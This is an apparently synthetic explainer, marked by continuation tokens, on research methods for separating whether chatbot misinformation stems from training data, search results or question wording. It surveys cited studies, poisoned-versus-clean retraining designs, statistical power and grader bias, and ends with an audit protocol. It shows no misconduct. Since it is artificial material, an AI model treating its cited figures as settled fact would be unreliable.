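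A model may also not search even when search is switched on. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro the same questions in several waves and let it decide whether to search. It almost never searched until instructed to. Testers therefore need to record whether the model searched, not only whether search was available.

If the system searched but still answered wrongly, further tests can narrow down the cause. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, separates failures to seek, trust and use evidence. The paper suggests putting a verified passage in the prompt, replacing it with a plausible false one, or moving it to another position.

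Walters and colleagues ran the first of these tests on 50 outdated claims about sports. Google's Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of them when it had to find the right Wikipedia page in a list of results, but none when the page was already in its prompt, so its errors evidently came from failing to find the page. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, endorsed 16 of 49 when it had to find the page and 8 of 49 when the page was in its prompt, so it also sometimes failed to use the evidence it was given.

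These laboratory setups can differ a good deal from the real product. Luna answered without opening a page in 53.6% of cases when it used its own web search, and in 9.9% when the researchers gave it a fixed list of results and their own tools for opening them.

### Facts that memory can't supply

Researchers can prevent a model from answering from memory by inventing the facts, as Shah and Ozgur did with their artificial worlds. The right answer can then come only from the pages, so if changing one page changes the answer, that page is the cause. But memory can also protect a model from false pages, so tests on invented facts probably overstate the danger for well-known subjects, though they are a reasonable guide to new or obscure ones.

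Real events can serve the same purpose if they happened after training ended. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) had three models forecast events that were settled only after all three had finished training, and scored how much each forecast depended on later information. The score was 0.2–0.6% without search and 16.7–18.5% with a search that was supposed to return only older pages. The models couldn't have learned that information in training, so it must have come from the search.

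### Old and new copies of the web

To find out whether the web has become a worse source, researchers could have the same model search archived copies of the web from, say, 2022 and 2026. The training and the software would be identical, so any difference in the answers would come from the pages.

A search engine's date filter is a poor substitute for an archive because it lets through later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used date filters to search for pages from before each of about 390 forecasting questions opened. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major later information. For 41% on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page revealed the answer. The pages with later information included a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but listed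 launches up to 2023, a 2016 article with a box of links to newer stories, and a page dated 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.

Reading the pages with major leaks improved a model's Brier score from 0.24 to 0.11. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using frozen, time-stamped copies instead. They used the same model to find the leaks and make the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times. However, people who checked a sample mostly agreed with its ratings.

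Even when researchers freeze the pages, the search engine can change. El Lahib and colleagues describe a system that searches Google live and keeps only the results it has in an old archive, so today's ranking determines which old pages the model sees. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) identifies another leak, in search systems that learn from past use. If researchers rebuild the usage record from the full log, later activity changes how the system ranks old documents. A faithful snapshot has to include the pages, the index, the ranking method and the usage record, all from the same date.

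Even with perfect snapshots, the 2026 web would differ from the 2022 web in more than its share of false text, since it would also contain new corrections of old myths. Comparing the two would show the net effect of four years of change, provided that the right answer to each question had stayed the same. To measure the effect of false pages alone, researchers would have to replace true pages with false ones within a single snapshot.

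### New models on a fixed collection

The reverse design keeps the pages the same and changes the model. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 hard questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so that researchers can vary the model and the search method separately.

The search method strongly affected accuracy. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with keyword search and 70.1% with a search method based on a language model. With the same change, Claude Opus 4 rose from 15.5% to 36.1%. Two chatbots searching the same web could therefore differ by 20 points because of their search tools alone.

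*The FACTS Leaderboard* describes a search test in which every model uses the same search engine, Brave. Brave searches the live web, so models tested months apart may still see different pages.

A fixed collection of pages can show whether newer models handle the same pages better, but not whether the web is getting worse. It also becomes less useful over time, because later models may have trained on its pages and learned the answers. Testing each new model without search as well would show how many of the questions it can answer from training alone.

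### Before and after the training cutoff

A model's training data contains little or nothing from after a date called its training cutoff. A hoax that first appeared after the cutoff can't have entered the weights during training, so if a chatbot repeats it, the cause is probably search or the prompt. An older hoax could have come from training, search or the prompt.

Walters and colleagues used this idea with 225 facts that had changed after February 16, 2026, the latest cutoff reported by any of their models' developers. They excluded changes announced before February and added unchanged facts as controls. The models almost never cited a page that contradicted their answer about a control fact, so the citation errors on changed facts did not just reflect a general tendency to miscite.

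The separation isn't exact. Without search, Luna still gave the current answer to 24 of 103 open questions, presumably by inference. Z.ai doesn't disclose a cutoff for GLM-5.3-Flash, so Walters and colleagues could only check that it behaved like the models with known cutoffs.

Old and new claims also differ in ways unrelated to training. For example, fact-checkers have had less time to address a new hoax. If a chatbot repeats new hoaxes more often than old ones, the cause could be missing knowledge in the weights, a lack of good pages to find, or both.

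### Retraining with a control

The most direct way to measure the effect of training is to train the same model on different text. When the concern is added falsehoods, the comparison needs a matched control like the ones in Tian and Rizoiu's *Misinformation Without Triggers*.

An experiment on the effect of losing sources needs a control that loses a similar amount of irrelevant text. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained an English model further on Persian text from which they had removed certain facts. For their control, they removed random sentences that didn't mention any of the people, places or things in the test.

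They also found that facts are hard to remove completely. Deleting the sentences that mentioned both Einstein and physics, for example, left enough clues elsewhere for a model to connect the two, so the team had to delete every sentence that mentioned the subject of the fact at all. Easy answer options also made the results harder to interpret, because a model can match a Persian name with an Iranian city without knowing where the person was born.

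In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited documents in the pretraining data of two OLMo 2 models and reran short stretches of the training in the original order. Replacing the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", made the models less likely to learn it, but their accuracy was still 31–67 points higher than if they had always picked the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either half stopped the models from learning the fact, but required changing 17–44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case.

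Nadkarni and colleagues also got different results when they repeated exactly the same training, which they attribute to small variations in how the work is spread across chips. They ran each version of this experiment five times. If researchers train only one clean model and one polluted model, a small difference between the two could be noise, however many questions they ask.

This design needs saved copies of the model from partway through training, along with the data in its original order. The Allen Institute publishes both for OLMo 2. Waight and colleagues had neither for commercial models, so they retrained an open one.

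### Tracing an answer to documents

If the training data is public, researchers can search it for the source of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a reply from an OLMo model with all 3.2 billion documents used to train it, about 4.6 trillion tokens. Using an alphabetical index of the text, the tool finds the longest word-for-word matches, keeps the most distinctive ones and displays up to ten documents for each, all in about 4.5 seconds.

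When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found those words in the training data and let the user open the page that contained them. Liu and colleagues caution that a match doesn't show that the page caused the answer or that the answer is true. The model may have learned the claim from other pages, and the matching page may quote a false claim to refute it.

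The tool also misses reworded sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with changed variable names. The tool worked on very short passages but did poorly on those longer than 15 tokens, because each changed name interrupted the match. If a model learned a rumor from many differently worded pages, the rumor would probably be just as hard to trace.

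Influence functions try to estimate causes directly. They approximate how a model's answer would change if the model had trained without a particular document:

$$\text{influence}(d, q) = g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_d$$

Here *g<sub>d</sub>* is the direction in which training on document *d* pushes the model's weights, and *g<sub>q</sub>* is the direction that would make answer *q* more likely. *H* describes how sharply the training error curves as the weights change. The score is high when these two directions are similar. Calculating *H* exactly is impractical for a large model, so researchers use approximations.

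*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) checked three approximation methods by retraining small models without the relevant text. It looked at the ten sentences that each method ranked as most influential for a fact. In one set of training text, at best 35% of these sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. In another set, taken from Wikipedia, at best 26% did. Many of the others mentioned only one half, such as Paris without France.

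Some of those sentences may really have helped, so a low score doesn't prove the method failed. Removing the text that supported the facts lowered accuracy by only 3–4 percentage points, from about 20%, which suggests the models had often reached the right answer without relying on that text. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) avoids this problem by training a model on invented facts, so the researchers know which documents contain each one.

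### Memory or the page

Another method uses a model's internal activations to predict whether an answer came from memory or from the text in its prompt. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to make this prediction.

The training examples were Wikipedia passages that left out a name if the model already knew it, so that the model had to remember it, and kept the name if the model didn't know it, so that the model had to read it. On new examples, the best probes scored up to 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Classifiers that saw only the passages scored 0.65–0.67, so the wording revealed part of the answer but not most of it.

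When the team paired a fact the model knew with an unrelated passage, the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it wasn't simply detecting whether the prompt contained a passage. Its score fell to 0.72 when the unrelated passage happened to contain the answer.

Brink and colleagues found that the risk of error rose by up to 70% when a model relied on a misleading passage instead of its memory, and by about 30% when it relied on its memory instead of a correct passage. A model could still answer wrongly even when it chose the right source.

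The method requires access to the model's weights and a new probe for each model. The team tested it on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on questions answered with a name. A probe could show that a false date came from the model's memory, but not which documents the model had learned it from.

### When both sources are polluted

Researchers who can control both the training text and the search results can test all four combinations. Suppose they get these rates of false answers (the numbers are invented):

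| | Clean search results | Polluted search results |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training text | 5% | 30% |
| Polluted training text | 9% | 45% |

Polluting only the training text adds 9 − 5 = 4 percentage points. Polluting only the search results adds 30 − 5 = 25. If the two effects simply added up, polluting both would give 5 + 4 + 25 = 34% false answers. The actual rate is 45%, and the extra 11 points are the interaction:

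$$45 - 30 - 9 + 5 = 11$$

The interaction means each kind of pollution does more harm when the other is present. Polluted search adds 25 points to a model with clean training and 36 points to one with polluted training. A plausible reason is that a model that has learned the truth can reject some false pages that a model trained on the falsehood would accept as confirmation. A test of polluted training that used only clean search results would find an effect of 4 points, but the effect is 15 points when the search results are polluted too.

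An audit of the finished product would measure only the 45% rate. There is also no single figure for how much of the increase is due to search. Cleaning up the search results alone would lower the rate by 36 points, and cleaning up the training text alone would lower it by 15. These add up to 51 points, more than the whole 40-point increase, because both figures include the 11-point interaction.

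Whether polluted training and polluted search appear to interact also depends on whether their effects are measured in percentage points or odds. Polluted training multiplies the odds of a false answer by 1.88, and polluted search multiplies them by 8.14. Multiplying the original odds by both gives a rate of 44.6%, close to the 45% in the table. Users do get more false answers, 11 percentage points more than the sum of the two separate effects, but this doesn't prove that the two kinds of pollution amplify each other.

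Wording can be a third factor. With a neutral and a leading version of each question, the four combinations become eight.

### How many answers a test needs

Small effects take a lot of answers to detect. Suppose false answers rise from 10% to 13%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The number of independent answers they need in each condition is then

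$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.090+0.113)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}770.$$

By the same formula, detecting the 25-point search effect in the invented example would take about 32 answers per condition, and detecting the 4-point training effect would take about 635. Small studies will therefore tend to find search effects and miss training effects.

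Answers about the same claim aren't independent. If each claim gets *m* answers and the correlation between them is ρ, the total has to be larger by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With ten answers per claim and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 2.8, so the test would need about 4,960 answers per condition, spread over 496 claims.

Asking the same questions in both conditions mostly cancels out differences in difficulty. If pollution made 5% of the answers false and 2% happened to change the other way, about 600 questions, each about a different claim, would be enough to detect the 3-point rise in false answers.

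### Answer keys and graders that use the same web

An answer key can be wrong or out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined time-sensitive questions from five popular tests. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the answers in each test's key appeared outdated for these questions, including 37% in TruthfulQA. One key still gave China as the most populous country. A model loses points when it gives the current answer to such a question. On one test, GPT-4o-mini would have been marked wrong for this reason on 24% of the time-sensitive questions.

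But Jiang and colleagues got their current answers from an automated web search. People who checked a sample judged that 89.5% of the answers matched the evidence the search had found. If that evidence was false, the new answer key would be false as well.

AI graders have the same weakness. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* that fact-checking systems that search for evidence do badly when that evidence is poor. They tested ways to judge a claim from a model's internal knowledge alone. A grader that works this way avoids polluted search results, but it may have learned the same falsehoods in training as the model it is grading.

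If pollution misleads the grader as well as the chatbot, most of the increase in false answers can go unmeasured. For example, pollution might raise the true rate of false answers from 10% to 30%. If the grader catches 95% of false answers when the web is clean but only 60% when it is polluted, the reported rate rises from 9.5% to 18%, an increase of 8.5 points instead of 20.

When Walters and colleagues checked whether a cited page contradicted the chatbot's reply, an AI grader could approve a citation only by quoting the archived page, and a person made every judgment against the chatbot. This makes it less likely that the chatbot is wrongly faulted, but the grader could still approve a bad citation.

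### Changes in the product and the questions

Companies update chatbots without saying so. If a tester gives a chatbot clean pages in March and polluted ones in June, an update in between could account for the result. Running both conditions on the same days, in random order, largely prevents this. Repeating the same questions can show how much the live product drifts. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* did this over 52 days, at intervals ranging from hours to weeks.

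The choice of claims can also create a false trend. Suppose a tester tries many hoaxes on a chatbot and keeps the ones that fool it. If each of these fools the chatbot half the time, a second test will show an error rate of about 50%, down from 100%, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Testers can avoid this by choosing the claims before trying them on any chatbot.

Some test questions have to stay private, because published ones can leak into later training data or turn up in searches. Undisclosed training data is a harder problem. An outsider can't confirm that a commercial model never saw a false claim, or that it did see the correction, so no commercial model can safely serve as the uncontaminated control in a training comparison.

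### A protocol

Outsiders can carry out the first six steps.

1. Choose at least 600 claims from sources that don't depend on chatbots' mistakes, such as official records and a random sample of published fact-checks. Include true claims as well as false ones. Record when each one first appeared, take the right answer from primary documents, and keep a third of the claims private.
2. Write a neutral and a leading question about each claim, in every language to be tested, and keep the wording the same throughout.
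3. Save a fixed set of search results for each claim. Make a second set in which false pages replace true ones of similar length, style and rank.
4. Choose a model whose version can be fixed. Ask it every question without search, with the clean results and with the polluted results, several times each and in random order. Record which pages it opens.
5. Put the same questions to the live product that week, and repeat them every month. Report this result separately, because it measures the whole product on the current web.
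6. Grade the replies without knowing which condition they came from, using the fixed answer key and no live search. Have people confirm every reply marked false and check a sample of those marked correct. Report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each wording and language, and calculate margins of error by claim.

These steps measure the effects of search and wording, but not the effect of training on a frontier model. That takes a seventh step.

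7. Start from one saved copy of the model and train several versions on false documents and several on matched true ones, at a dose close to what survives the developer's own filters. To test the loss of sources, remove reliable documents from some versions and an equal amount of unrelated text from others. Then run steps 4 and 6 on all of them.

Academic groups can do this with open models such as OLMo. For a frontier model, only the developer has the weights, the data and the computing power. A developer that didn't want to publish its training data could still let outside researchers choose the claims and grade the replies. It could also disclose training cutoffs and product updates, and search its own data for the test claims, which would cost far less than retraining.
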